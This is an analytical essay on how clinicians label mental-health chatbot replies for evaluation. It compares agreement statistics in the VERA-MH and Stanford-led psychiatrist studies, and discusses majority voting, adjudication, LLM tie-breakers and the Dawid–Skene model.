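The conflict also appears in real labels. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) studied 5,126 Reddit posts about using AI for emotional support or therapy. Two authors, who were not acting as clinicians, independently labelled 100 of the posts on 13 questions, such as whether the writer trusted the AI or had noticed any results. Depending on the question, raw agreement ranged from 74% to 95%, kappa from 0.37 to 0.60, and AC1 from 0.64 to 0.94. On several questions, most posts in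 the full collection didn't mention the subject, and this kind of imbalance makes kappa and AC1 diverge.

Aghakhani and Rezapour describe their agreement as substantial to near-perfect. That fits the AC1 values, but kappas of 0.37 to 0.60 are usually called "fair" to "moderate". Earlier, they had checked an LLM's decisions about which posts were relevant, using 100 posts it had accepted and 100 it had rejected. Fleiss' kappa was 0.90, partly because the question was simpler and they had refined the model's instructions until agreement was high. The even split between accepted and rejected posts also kept kappa from falling as it does when labels are rare.

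### VERA-MH: clinicians who mostly agreed

Two studies from 2026 asked experienced clinicians to judge LLM replies with a written rubric, and they came to nearly opposite results.

The more encouraging study is *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). It tested VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an open-source evaluation of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed at the mental-health company Spring Health. LLMs played users based on ten profiles written by clinicians. The users ranged from having no suicidal thoughts to being in immediate danger, and some spoke openly while others only hinted. These simulated users held 90 conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

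Six licensed clinicians from Spring Health rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot they were reading. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists independently rated each conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, held a supportive conversation and kept to the limits of AI. This produced 1,350 ratings.

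The clinicians' answers to a 30-item form determined these ratings. Most items were yes-or-no questions about specific faults, such as failing to provide a crisis resource. For each dimension, questions about the most harmful faults came first. A single "yes" produced the rating "high potential for harm", and the clinician moved on to the next dimension. If the clinician found none of these faults, questions about lesser ones followed, and a "yes" there produced "suboptimal but low potential for harm". A conversation with no faults on a dimension got "best practice", and one with no sign of risk got "not relevant".

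All three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of the 450 cases, two agreed in 113, and all three differed in one. Compared in pairs, their ratings matched 83% of the time. Given how often the clinicians used each rating, pairs drawn at random would have matched 28% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − (0.17 ÷ 0.72), or about 0.77. An LLM judge that applied the same rubric reached 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus.

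When clinicians disagreed, their ratings were often far apart. The most common mismatch, 63 of 229, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Such gaps arise easily because one serious item on the form can move a rating from the top to the bottom. If one clinician thinks the chatbot asked clearly enough about suicidal thoughts and another thinks it didn't, their ratings end up at opposite ends of the scale.

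Agreement was also lower on each dimension than on all five pooled, where alpha was 0.77. In the supplement to the paper's first version, Bentley and colleagues give an alpha of 0.74 for the limits of AI, 0.73 for asking about risk, 0.63 for guiding users to help, 0.55 for detecting risk and 0.45 for supportive conversation. The pooled figure is higher because pooling raises the disagreement expected by chance. More than half of the ratings for asking about risk were "high potential for harm", compared with 4 of the 270 for detecting risk. Clinicians who knew only which dimension they were rating could therefore agree more often than ratings drawn at random from all five dimensions.

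So 0.77 partly reflects differences between the questions. For a developer who wants to know whether clinicians agree about supportive conversation, 0.45 is the more relevant figure. It is also hard to interpret, because only two of those 270 ratings were "high potential for harm", and rare labels cause the same problem for alpha as for kappa.

The choice of raters probably raised agreement too. Six counsellors and therapists began the training, which included three rounds of practice on 40 conversations, and the team kept the four whose ratings were closest to an expert psychologist's. In the main study, the three raters split two to one 113 times, and the psychologist was in the minority in only 7 of those cases. If all three had been equally likely to dissent, the number would have been about 38. The psychologist may have been a good judge of what colleagues would think, or the others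 may have learned to rate like the psychologist. Selecting and training raters this way is reasonable for building a consistent benchmark, but it is a poor test of how far clinicians in general agree.

### The Stanford-led study: psychiatrists who rarely agreed

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three US-trained psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies, each to a single message. The researchers wrote the messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD, varying the severity and how openly the user described the problem. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of the messages. After a 90-minute calibration session, every psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

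| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha | Mean, Rater A | Mean, Rater B | Mean, Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
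| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight single-rater ICCs fall below 0.40, which is poor by a common convention. Averaging three raters' scores lifts six of the factors to "fair". The formula for averages implies that the boundaries factor would need a panel of 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75, which counts as excellent.

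Psychiatrists don't always agree in ordinary practice either. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, even though the clinicians could talk to the patient.

#### Where they disagreed most

To compare topics, Jafari and colleagues measured how far, on average, the three scores for a reply lay from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The figure was 0.602 for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.564 for delusions. It was lowest for ADHD, at 0.461.

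The psychiatrists disagreed on every topic, and somewhat more on the most dangerous ones. The paper's abstract lists suicide and self-harm as the topics with the most disagreement, but disagreement was marginally higher on hallucinations. The difference in disagreement between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, though it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

Boundaries had the lowest agreement of any factor, with an alpha of −0.203, which is worse than chance. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that rater A gave a 4. The negative alpha mostly reflects C's different scoring standard, rather than C liking the replies A disliked. A difference in standards can make alpha negative by itself. If A gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2, their scores for the same reply would never match, while two scores drawn at random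 from the combined set would match about half the time. Alpha would then be close to −1, even though neither rater had ranked any reply above another.

#### Which way the harm scales run

The paper is inconsistent about which direction its two harm scales run. In the discussion of the results, higher scores mean more potential harm, but in the rubric, a severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and 5 means no foreseeable harm.

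The rubric, in which 5 is the best harm score, is almost certainly right. The rating screen displayed its descriptions beside each reply, so the psychiatrists would have followed them. Average harm scores ranged from 3.94 to 4.78, so if high scores meant danger, the typical reply would have been rated near the most dangerous end of the scale. Jafari and colleagues also calculate each rater's overall mean from all eight factors without reversing the harm scores, and they treat a higher mean as more lenient. This makes sense only if a high harm score is good.

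With the scales read in the right direction, Rater C was the strictest rater on boundaries and empathy but the least worried about harm, and Rater B saw the most harm. Jafari and colleagues infer instead that C saw the replies as both more harmful and less adequate than the others did, and they attribute all of C's scores to a single strict outlook. The corrected reading undercuts that explanation. Adding half a point to all of C's ratings would not reconcile the psychiatrists either, because the strictest rater changes from factor to factor.

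#### What the psychiatrists said

The team interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and mostly passed replies that couldn't. Rater B cared whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. Rater C stressed culture and the user's circumstances. Since a chatbot can't know how isolated someone is or whom they could turn to, C wanted it to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave high marks for boundaries only to replies that did.

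Jafari and colleagues call these three outlooks safety-first, engagement-centred and culturally informed. All three are recognisable ways of practising psychiatry, but only one psychiatrist in the study represented each, so differences between outlooks can't be separated from differences between individuals. The psychiatrists also rated each reply only once, so their consistency with their own ratings is unknown.

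### Why the results differ so much

The topic can't explain the gap. VERA-MH is entirely about suicide risk, which was among the topics that divided the psychiatrists most.

The choice of statistic explains little of the gap. Both teams calculated a pooled alpha, which was 0.77 for the VERA-MH clinicians and 0.147 for the psychiatrists. Raw agreement also differed widely, with pairs of clinicians matching 83% of the time on VERA-MH's four ratings and pairs of psychiatrists giving identical scores 32% to 38% of the time. Exact matches are harder to get on a five-point scale, but not by enough to explain that difference.

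A lack of variety among the replies may have lowered some of the psychiatrists' agreement figures. If nearly every reply is harmless, raters have few real differences to detect, and the ICC falls much as kappa does when unsafe replies are rare. The high harm scores suggest that this happened on the two harm factors. Ratings in VERA-MH varied more, with 31% "best practice" and 24% "high potential for harm". A lack of variety can't explain, however, why two psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries were 1.69 points apart.

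Clinicians might agree more when they rate whole conversations, which tell them more about the user. Rater B pointed out that when psychiatrists judge a single reply, each has to imagine who is receiving it, and they may imagine different people. However, an earlier VERA-MH pilot suggests that more context is not enough. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) had 15 licensed clinicians rate 75 simulated conversations, with at least three clinicians for each. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 43% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 36%, on whether the chatbot took appropriate action in response to risk.

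The rise from 43% to 83% is the best evidence that agreement depends heavily on procedure. Belli and colleagues blamed the lower figure on limited training and unclear differences between the ratings, and they worked on both before the main study. But the raters and the conversations also changed, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

I think the checklist is the most likely reason for much of the gap, and the best evidence is how each study handled boundaries. In the psychiatrists' rubric, a 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 meant that the chatbot clearly stated its role and recommended professional care when needed. Many sensible replies fit neither description, such as one that contains no disclaimer, makes no diagnosis and suggests seeing a doctor. Rater C gave such replies a 2 because they lacked a disclaimer. Rater A thought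 it was enough that a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

VERA-MH's form has separate questions for these faults. A chatbot is rated suboptimal if it fails to remind the user that it is an AI, and rated as having high potential for harm if it diagnoses the user. Boundaries had the lowest clinician agreement of the eight factors in the Stanford-led study, while the limits of AI had the highest of the five dimensions in VERA-MH.

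A proper test would have the same clinicians rate the same replies with both kinds of form, but neither team did this. What clinicians are asked to judge probably matters too. The experts in *MATRI* used a 1-to-3 scale throughout and still agreed much better on correctness than on communication. But the psychiatrists agreed no better on correctness than on empathy, so clinicians don't always agree more on factual questions.

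The effect of a shared employer is also untested. Colleagues at one company may have the same training and habits for handling risk, and the company whose clinicians rated the conversations had also developed the rubric. Profession may also have affected agreement, since none of VERA-MH's six raters was a psychiatrist. Clinicians from several unconnected organisations could largely settle these questions by applying the VERA-MH form to the same 90 conversations. If their alpha stayed near 0.77, the form would account for most of the agreement.

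### Is the disagreement principled?

Jafari and colleagues argue that their three psychiatrists disagreed because each had a different but coherent idea of good care, and that averaging those ideas produces a standard none of them holds. They present the study as proof that this can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does, and call for replication with other panels.

They also doubt that *adjudication*, settling disagreements through discussion or a further rater's decision, would help. They think a longer calibration session than the one the psychiatrists had might teach raters to conform instead of judging independently. They also say that the psychiatrists understood the rubric, so to agree, one of them would have to give up a clinical philosophy. Finally, adjudication makes sense only if there is a correct answer to uncover, and as Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a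 good response."

A better rubric and more training might still reduce these disagreements. Ninety minutes is short for eight factors with five levels each, and VERA-MH's raters practised on 40 conversations. Rater C's consistent scores don't prove that a philosophy caused them, because someone who reads an ambiguous rubric one way will apply that reading every time. On boundaries, both the rater's philosophy and the rubric seem to have contributed, since C held a view about disclaimers and the rubric left room for it. If the raters had been asked whether the reply says that it comes from an AI, A and C could have given the same answer while still disagreeing about how much it matters.

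A defender of adjudication can also deny that it needs a correct answer, because clinicians can apply a standard they disagree with. For example, a team could decide that its chatbot must identify itself as an AI, and clinicians who find this unnecessary could still label whether it did. The label would then mean "meets this team's standard", which is a more modest but much clearer claim than "is good care".

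I think this reply succeeds for boundaries, but it moves the dispute from the raters to whoever writes the rubric, where an agreement statistic can't detect it. If VERA-MH's rubric had treated reminders about AI as unnecessary, its clinicians might have reached an alpha of 0.74 on that rule too. The worry about conformity is also partly justified when a team keeps only the trainees who agree most with its expert.

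Training also seems to have limits, since the workshop in the cognitive atrophy project produced only modest gains. A question about empathy is also much harder to split into smaller ones than a question about disclaimers, because a reply can contain all the recommended phrases and still sound cold.

Some of the raters' apparent disagreement about principles comes from uncertainty about facts. Rater B believes that a cold reply drives people away, and Rater C believes that users need to be told they are talking to an AI. A developer could test both by varying the replies and checking whether users stay, seek help or come to rely too much on the chatbot. The results wouldn't settle every argument about values, but they might change a psychiatrist's mind, which a longer calibration session shouldn't do.

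Jafari and colleagues would still combine clinicians' labels in the usual way where agreement is adequate, but they recommend checking agreement on each dimension separately first. They treat an alpha below 0.67 as too low to rely on. By that rule, even VERA-MH's clinicians agreed well enough on only two of five dimensions: asking about risk and keeping to the limits of AI.

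## How a majority vote turns several labels into one

Clinicians can disagree about an output, but evaluators need a single correct answer before they can score a chatbot, so many take a majority vote. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of labelled text collections, found majority voting in 34% of them, more than any other method. For 46%, the publications explained the method of combining labels unclearly or not at all.

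### Counting the votes

For a yes-or-no label, such as whether a message is appropriate, the evaluators:

1. have each clinician label every output alone;
2. count the labels for each output;
3. compare the count with a threshold, which for a simple majority is more than half of the votes;
4. apply a tie rule to any output where no label reached the threshold.

If the vote is tied, evaluators might bring in another clinician, have the clinicians discuss the output, choose the more cautious label or drop the output from the test. They should set the vote threshold and the tie rule before they see any labels, or they could choose whichever rules make their chatbot look best. In *Ran Score* (2026), six radiologists labelled X-ray reports and a label needed four votes, so a three-three split was not enough for either side.

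With more than two categories, there may be no majority. Evaluators can then use the most common label, called the *plurality*. On an ordered scale, this label can be badly misleading. For example, two of five clinicians might see no sign of suicide risk in a user, while one sees a passive wish to be dead, one sees active suicidal thoughts and one sees a plan. The plurality label would be "no sign of risk", although three of the five saw some risk. The middle rating would be "passive wish to be dead".

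The threshold also affects which kind of mistake ends up in the ground truth. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 messages are inappropriate. Three clinicians each catch 80% of the inappropriate messages and wrongly flag 10% of the acceptable ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| A message counts as inappropriate if | Inappropriate messages missed | Acceptable messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
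| Any clinician flags it | Fewer than 1 | 257 |
| At least two flag it | 5 | 27 |
| All three flag it | 24 | 1 |

Letting any one clinician flag a message works well as a first search for harm, provided that someone then checks the flags, since five in six are false alarms here. Requiring all three clinicians to flag a message is a poor choice for a safety test because it misses about half of the bad messages, and a chatbot that sends them would look much safer than it is.

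Some evaluators instead keep only the outputs on which all the clinicians agreed. This gives cleaner labels but also makes the test easier, because the outputs that clinicians disagree on are probably also harder for chatbots.

### When voting helps

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

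0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So the vote is right 89.6% of the time, or about 94% with five raters. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described this effect in his jury theorem, which also shows that voting can reduce accuracy. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that further.

Four raters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority in 82% of cases, a tie in 15% and a wrong majority in 3%. If the evaluators settle ties by tossing a coin, 89.6% of the labels are right, exactly the same as with three raters. The fourth rater improves accuracy only if the evaluators have a better way to settle ties. If the raters discussed the ties and always reached the right answer, 97% of the labels would be right.

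### CaiTI's four therapists

Nie and colleagues used the majority vote of four therapists as the ground truth for CaiTI's user study, but they don't say how they handled two-against-two ties. They also report no agreement statistic, so readers can't estimate how often ties occurred.

Ties may have been uncommon, since most outputs were easy to judge. But even if each therapist was right 95% of the time, four independent votes would split evenly on 1.4% of outputs. That is about 80 of the roughly 5,800 outputs they labelled, more than the 69 empathic messages they found inappropriate.

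A few ties could change the study's most impressive result. The Reasoner that checks follow-up replies made 2,120 decisions. It accepted only one reply labeled invalid by the therapists' vote and rejected 42 labeled valid. If the therapists had split evenly on ten of the accepted replies and the team had counted ties as valid, counting them as invalid instead would raise the number of missed invalid replies from one to 11. The same change would turn any ties among the 42 rejected replies from false alarms into correct decisions. The paper doesn't mention ties, so readers can't tell which of these applied.

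### Mistakes that clinicians share

All these calculations assume that raters make mistakes independently. Real clinicians have similar training and find the same cases difficult, so a vote removes fewer of their mistakes than the formula predicts.

For *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) filmed three psychiatric interviews in which a trained performer portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia. Then 108 clinicians from three German hospitals, most of them early in their careers, watched one or more of the videos. They rated 100 possible symptoms as absent, present or not assessable, meaning the interview gave too little information. Each video received 39 to 53 sets of ratings.

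Three senior psychiatrists set the reference answers by rating each video alone and then discussing it until they all agreed, which took about three hours per video. The average clinician matched the reference answers 68% of the time. The clinicians' most common rating matched them on 231 of the 300 items, or 77%.

Voting helped, but far less than it would have if the clinicians' mistakes had been independent. About 40 independent raters, each with a 68% chance of being right on every item, would have produced a correct vote about 99% of the time. The clinicians instead made their mistakes on the same items. On 44 of the 69 items where their most common rating was wrong, the experts had answered "not assessable" but the clinicians had decided that the symptom was present or absent. Adding another hundred clinicians with the same habit would not have corrected those votes.

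It is debatable whether this habit is a mistake. The three experts had contributed to the manual for this rating system and trained people to use it, so they had reason to apply its rules strictly. Working clinicians may fill gaps on purpose because they have to decide what to do with the patient. The clinicians also had much less time than the experts, only 15 minutes beyond the length of the video.

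### Rare harms that most raters miss

Voting helps least with harmful messages, which matter most in a safety test. If each of three raters catches 60% of the harmful messages and they miss different ones at random, the majority catches only 65%. If they all miss the same ones, it catches 60%. Overall accuracy hides this when harmful messages are rare. If 30 of 1,000 messages are harmful and there are no false alarms, each rater is right about 99% of the time, but the majority still misses about 11 of the 30 even if their misses are random.

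When each rater catches fewer than half of the harms, a majority vote is worse at catching them than a single rater. This can happen when people check long answers for small errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) collected chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers looked for factual errors in each section of the answers. Cecil and Freedman also had GPT-5 look for errors, then sent 834 sections, nearly all disputed, to medical experts and fact-checkers.

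The average first annotator caught 21% of the errors, measured against labels that included the experts' decisions. Three such annotators voting independently would catch about 11% by majority vote, or 51% if one flag were enough. The medical experts saw a major error in 35% of their initial judgements.

### When the result depends on the panel

Clinicians can also differ because they apply different standards, and then a vote only shows which standard has more supporters on the panel.

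In a hypothetical evaluation, a chatbot gives 100 kind and sensible replies, 60 of which don't mention that they come from an AI. Of five available clinicians, two consider this disclosure essential and fail every reply without it. The other three consider it unnecessary and pass all 100. An evaluator who recruits three of the five could form ten different panels. Three of these panels include both strict clinicians and would fail 60 replies by majority vote. The other seven would pass every reply. The share of replies labelled acceptable is therefore either 40% or 100%, depending on which clinicians the evaluator recruits.

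None of these clinicians is careless, and each would give the same labels again next month. If all five labelled the replies, a majority vote would pass every one, but only because the lenient clinicians happen to outnumber the strict ones. A much larger panel would show how common each view is in the profession, but not which view is right. Jafari and colleagues, whose psychiatrists differed over disclaimers in much this way, argue that neither aggregating labels nor adding raters can resolve such differences.

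### What wrong labels do to a score

Any mistakes that survive the vote affect the chatbot's score. For yes-or-no labels, a system matches the ground truth when both are right or when both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent:

apparent accuracy = (system accuracy × label accuracy) + (system error rate × label error rate)

If 95% of the labels are right, a system that is right 97% of the time scores about 92% against them (0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.923). Even a perfect system would score only 95%. A system that is right 90% of the time would score 86%, so the two systems are still in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from 7 points to 6.3.

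The score can also be too high if the mistakes aren't independent. If all of the first system's mistakes fell on outputs that the clinicians also got wrong, it would match 98% of the labels, one percentage point above its true accuracy.

Wrong labels distort a program's measured performance even more when the positive class is rare. If 50 of 1,000 user replies are invalid, and clinicians mislabel 5% of the invalid replies and 5% of the valid ones, they will call about 95 replies invalid, and half of those will really be valid. A program that classifies every reply correctly will then seem to have missed half of the invalid replies.

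CaiTI's figures are very different. They imply that the therapists, by majority vote, labeled 99 follow-up replies invalid and that the Reasoner flagged 98 of them. If the voted labels had been wrong on 5% of the valid replies, there would have been about 100 more "invalid" replies, and the Reasoner would have accepted most of them as valid. So either the voted labels were well over 95% accurate on valid replies, or the therapists and the Reasoner made the same mistakes. The first explanation is quite possible, because four independent therapists who are each right 95% of the time almost never produce a wrong majority. But the therapists may also have seen the Reasoner's decisions, which the paper neither confirms nor rules out.

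In the most extreme example, Cecil and Freedman scored GPT-5's error flags against two sets of labels. They found that 2% of the flags were correct when scored against only the sections where all the first annotators agreed, compared with 90% when the labels also included the medical experts' decisions. A hospital would reject GPT-5 based on the first figure but might buy it based on the second.

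The true value is probably closer to the second figure, but 90% is too high. GPT-5's flags had helped decide which sections the experts reviewed, and the experts read its comments before giving their final answers. Fresh runs of GPT-5, whose flags were not used in the selection, had lower precision and recall, though they still found far more errors than a single annotator. The 2% figure is also weak evidence about majority voting, because those labels counted an error only when the annotators agreed unanimously, which happened in only six sections.

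### Adjudication

In the usual version of adjudication, the raters first label the outputs alone, and the evaluators pick out those on which the raters disagreed. The raters then explain their labels to each other and either reach agreement or leave the decision to a senior colleague.

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) is the classic comparison of majority voting with discussion in medical AI. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs for eye damage caused by diabetes, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. They agreed that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Individually, the specialists had caught 74% to 82% of these cases. The majority vote of their original grades had caught 88%, missing 25 cases, and had wrongly placed ten milder cases in this group.

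The same three specialists produced the votes and the consensus, so these figures can't prove that the consensus was closer to the truth. But the reasons for the disagreements make it likely. When Krause and colleagues compared the consensus with the majority vote of three other eye doctors, the two differed most often because the voters had overlooked a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. A specialist who sees the bulge can point it out, and the others will usually agree that it is there.

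Discussion also revealed that some of the specialists had been looking for fatty deposits in a wider area of the retina than the protocol specified, which nobody would have noticed if they had only voted. The specialists agreed on the narrower area and reassessed the affected photographs.

Label quality can also change how much better a new model looks than an older one. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separating moderate or worse disease from the rest, an older model scored 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the consensus, which gave better labels. The improved model scored 0.986 against both, so its lead looked bigger against the consensus.

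Some disagreements between clinicians about mental-health conversations arise because one of them missed something, such as a mention of pills five messages earlier, and a colleague can point it out. Others concern matters of degree, such as whether a reply is too cold, where nobody can point to an exact threshold. In calibration sessions for *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots' conversations with teenagers, clinicians concluded that the ground truth of clinical safety can be quite subjective. They found it difficult to agree on the right balance between approaches to safety, so they tried to establish workable standards instead.

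Adjudicators also disagree with each other. Two medical experts working for Cecil and Freedman gave the same answer on 92 of the 114 sections they both reviewed, and two fact-checkers agreed on 137 of 203. Discussion also brings back the risk that labellers will defer to a senior colleague, which separate labelling avoids.

After relabelling a dataset, it is sensible to keep the old labels and score everything against both sets. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that the original labels for some medical images conflicted systematically with both human annotators and an AI model. A radiologist and two trainees then relabelled the images without seeing any earlier answers, and reached a consensus. The study ran its statistical models against both sets and described the new one as a competing expert reference, not a proven improvement. If a chatbot beats its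 rival under both sets, the choice of labels matters much less.

### Who should break a tie?

Lenz and colleagues also tested what to do when two clinicians disagree. They simulated 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had rated the same video. The two members of a pair gave different ratings 35.5% of the time, and the team compared three ways of choosing a final one:

- pick one of the two ratings at random;
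- use the rating of a randomly chosen board-certified clinician who had watched the same video;
- use the rating of GPT-5.1, which had read a transcript and the definitions of the symptoms.

The table gives the share of disputed ratings for which each method produced the experts' answer.

| Interview | Random choice | Board-certified clinician | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
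| Mania | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.1 was the most accurate tie-breaker for depression and mania, and the board-certified clinicians were the most accurate for schizophrenia. Both were clearly better than chance in all three interviews.

Random choice did worse than 50% because sometimes neither clinician was right. When one of two disagreeing clinicians is right, a random choice between them is correct half the time, so an accuracy of 0.41 to 0.46 means that both were wrong in 8% to 18% of disagreements. A tie-breaker can get those cases right only if it can choose a third answer, as the board-certified clinicians and GPT-5.1 could.

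The comparison between GPT-5.1 and the board-certified clinicians is uncertain. Only three of these clinicians rated the schizophrenia video, and each condition had only one interview. Lenz and colleagues also chose GPT-5.1 from ten models because it did best on these same interviews, which they acknowledge makes its results look better than they would on new ones. On the other hand, it had only text, which did not show how the patient moved or looked. Of 27 ratings that depended on seeing the patient, it marked 17 as not assessable.

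Evaluators should be wary of letting an LLM break ties when they build the ground truth for a chatbot. If GPT-5.1 settled the difficult cases and evaluators then tested a chatbot that runs on GPT-5.1, the chatbot would get credit for matching its own model's labels.

### Votes between runs of the same model

GPT-5.1's ratings in that study also came from a majority vote, taken across three runs of the same model. Voting across runs removes some of the randomness in an LLM's answers, but it doesn't add an independent judgment, because every run has the same training and the same systematic errors.

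In this case, the vote made little difference. GPT-5.1 matched the clinicians on 72% of the items with the vote and on 73% with its randomness set to zero. Giving every item the clinicians' most common rating would have matched them on 77%.

Runs of one model can all agree and still be wrong. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label distorted thinking in 2,530 messages that people had written to therapists. One came from a mother whose five-year-old said she was hearing voices. With one set of instructions, GPT-4 labelled it "personalization", meaning that the mother took undue blame, in all five runs, while GPT-4o found no distortion in any of its five. A majority vote over each model's runs would have produced two conflicting labels, each with unanimous support.

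The team required more than a majority, keeping only labels that appeared in at least four of the five runs. GPT-4's highest Fleiss' kappa between runs was 0.78. Three psychology experts then reviewed 101 messages on which GPT-4's labels differed from earlier human ones. They showed no clear preference for either set of labels, and the kappa among the experts was 0.20. Voting cannot supply information that the messages lack. Sharma and colleagues point out that many of them described events without stating a thought, and that a therapist would have asked another question before naming a distortion.

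Different prompts make a panel of LLM judges somewhat more varied than repeated runs of the same prompt do. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), five LLM judges, each with a differently framed rubric, decided whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. A patient-trial pair received a label only if all five judges gave a definite verdict, which happened for 552 of 590 pairs. The label was the verdict that at least three judges gave. The paper uses these labels to compare systems and states that they are not meant to replace clinicians' decisions.

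### The Dawid–Skene model

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight, even if one is careful and another flags messages almost at random. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way of estimating each rater's error rates and the correct labels together, without an answer key. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos labelled for signs such as boredom and confusion, gives a clear outline of the procedure:

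1. Estimate the most likely correct label for every item from the raters' labels.
2. Compare each rater with those labels to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Work out the most likely labels again, giving more weight to raters who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing much.

For yes-or-no labels, the model estimates two things about each rater: how often they flag a truly positive case, and how often they wrongly flag a negative one. It also estimates how common positive cases are. In the third step, it starts with the odds that any message is positive and multiplies them by one number per rater. If the rater flagged the message, the number is:

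chance of flagging a positive case ÷ chance of flagging a negative case

If the rater didn't flag the case, the number is the chance that they leave a positive case unflagged divided by the chance that they leave a negative case unflagged.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's messages are inappropriate, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. Therapist A catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Therapists B and C each catch 50% and wrongly flag 5%. Only A flags a particular message. A's flag multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, and each missing flag from B and C multiplies them by 0.50 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. The odds become roughly 2.8 to 1, a 73% chance that the message is inappropriate, but a majority vote would have passed it.

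According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the model does better than majority voting when raters have different patterns of error. The paper also describes an extension, GLAD, that allows for some items being harder than others. GLAD multiplies the rater's ability by the item's easiness and converts the result into the probability that the rater is right. A rater with an ability of 2 would be right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but 60% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2.

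Dawid and Skene's model has the same main weakness as voting. It assumes that the raters' labels are independent once the true label is known, as *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) explains. If two therapists tend to miss the same kind of problem, the model will treat their agreement as evidence that both are accurate, and may give a lower accuracy estimate to the one colleague who notices it. It would also estimate a high error rate for a psychiatrist who consistently applies a minority standard.

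The model also needs plenty of data. With three categories, it estimates six error rates for each rater, and if only a few messages are truly harmful, there is little data for estimating the rates on those messages. The model can then fit chance patterns in the data. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) describes this as a drawback of the original model and proposes simpler versions. For a project like CaiTI, with four therapists and very few bad messages, the estimates of how well each therapist spots harm would be unreliable.

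This may partly explain why few teams use it. The 2023 survey of text collections found only two publications that did, and one team that tried a similar statistical method reported better results from a plain majority vote. The survey's authors were surprised that voting was so dominant, since other research has shown that more elaborate methods can produce better labels.

### Keeping every label

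Evaluators can also use the share of raters who chose each label as the reference, instead of picking a single label. If three of four therapists consider a message acceptable and the fourth considers it inappropriate, the reference is 75% acceptable and 25% inappropriate. A program that labels the message acceptable might then score 0.75 points instead of 1.

A majority vote discards the record of how many clinicians chose each label. In the VERA-MH study by Bentley and colleagues, the three clinicians split two to one on about a quarter of the ratings. After a majority vote, these would look the same as the unanimous ones. A developer who kept the counts could report accuracy separately for split and unanimous ratings, and would probably worry more about a mistake on a message that every clinician had rejected.

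Keeping the labels also lets other people apply their own threshold. A company building a crisis service could count every message that even one clinician flagged, while a researcher comparing two wellness apps could use the majority. For this to work, the records have to show which rater gave which label. Otherwise nobody can tell whether 50 objections came from one strict therapist or from different people.

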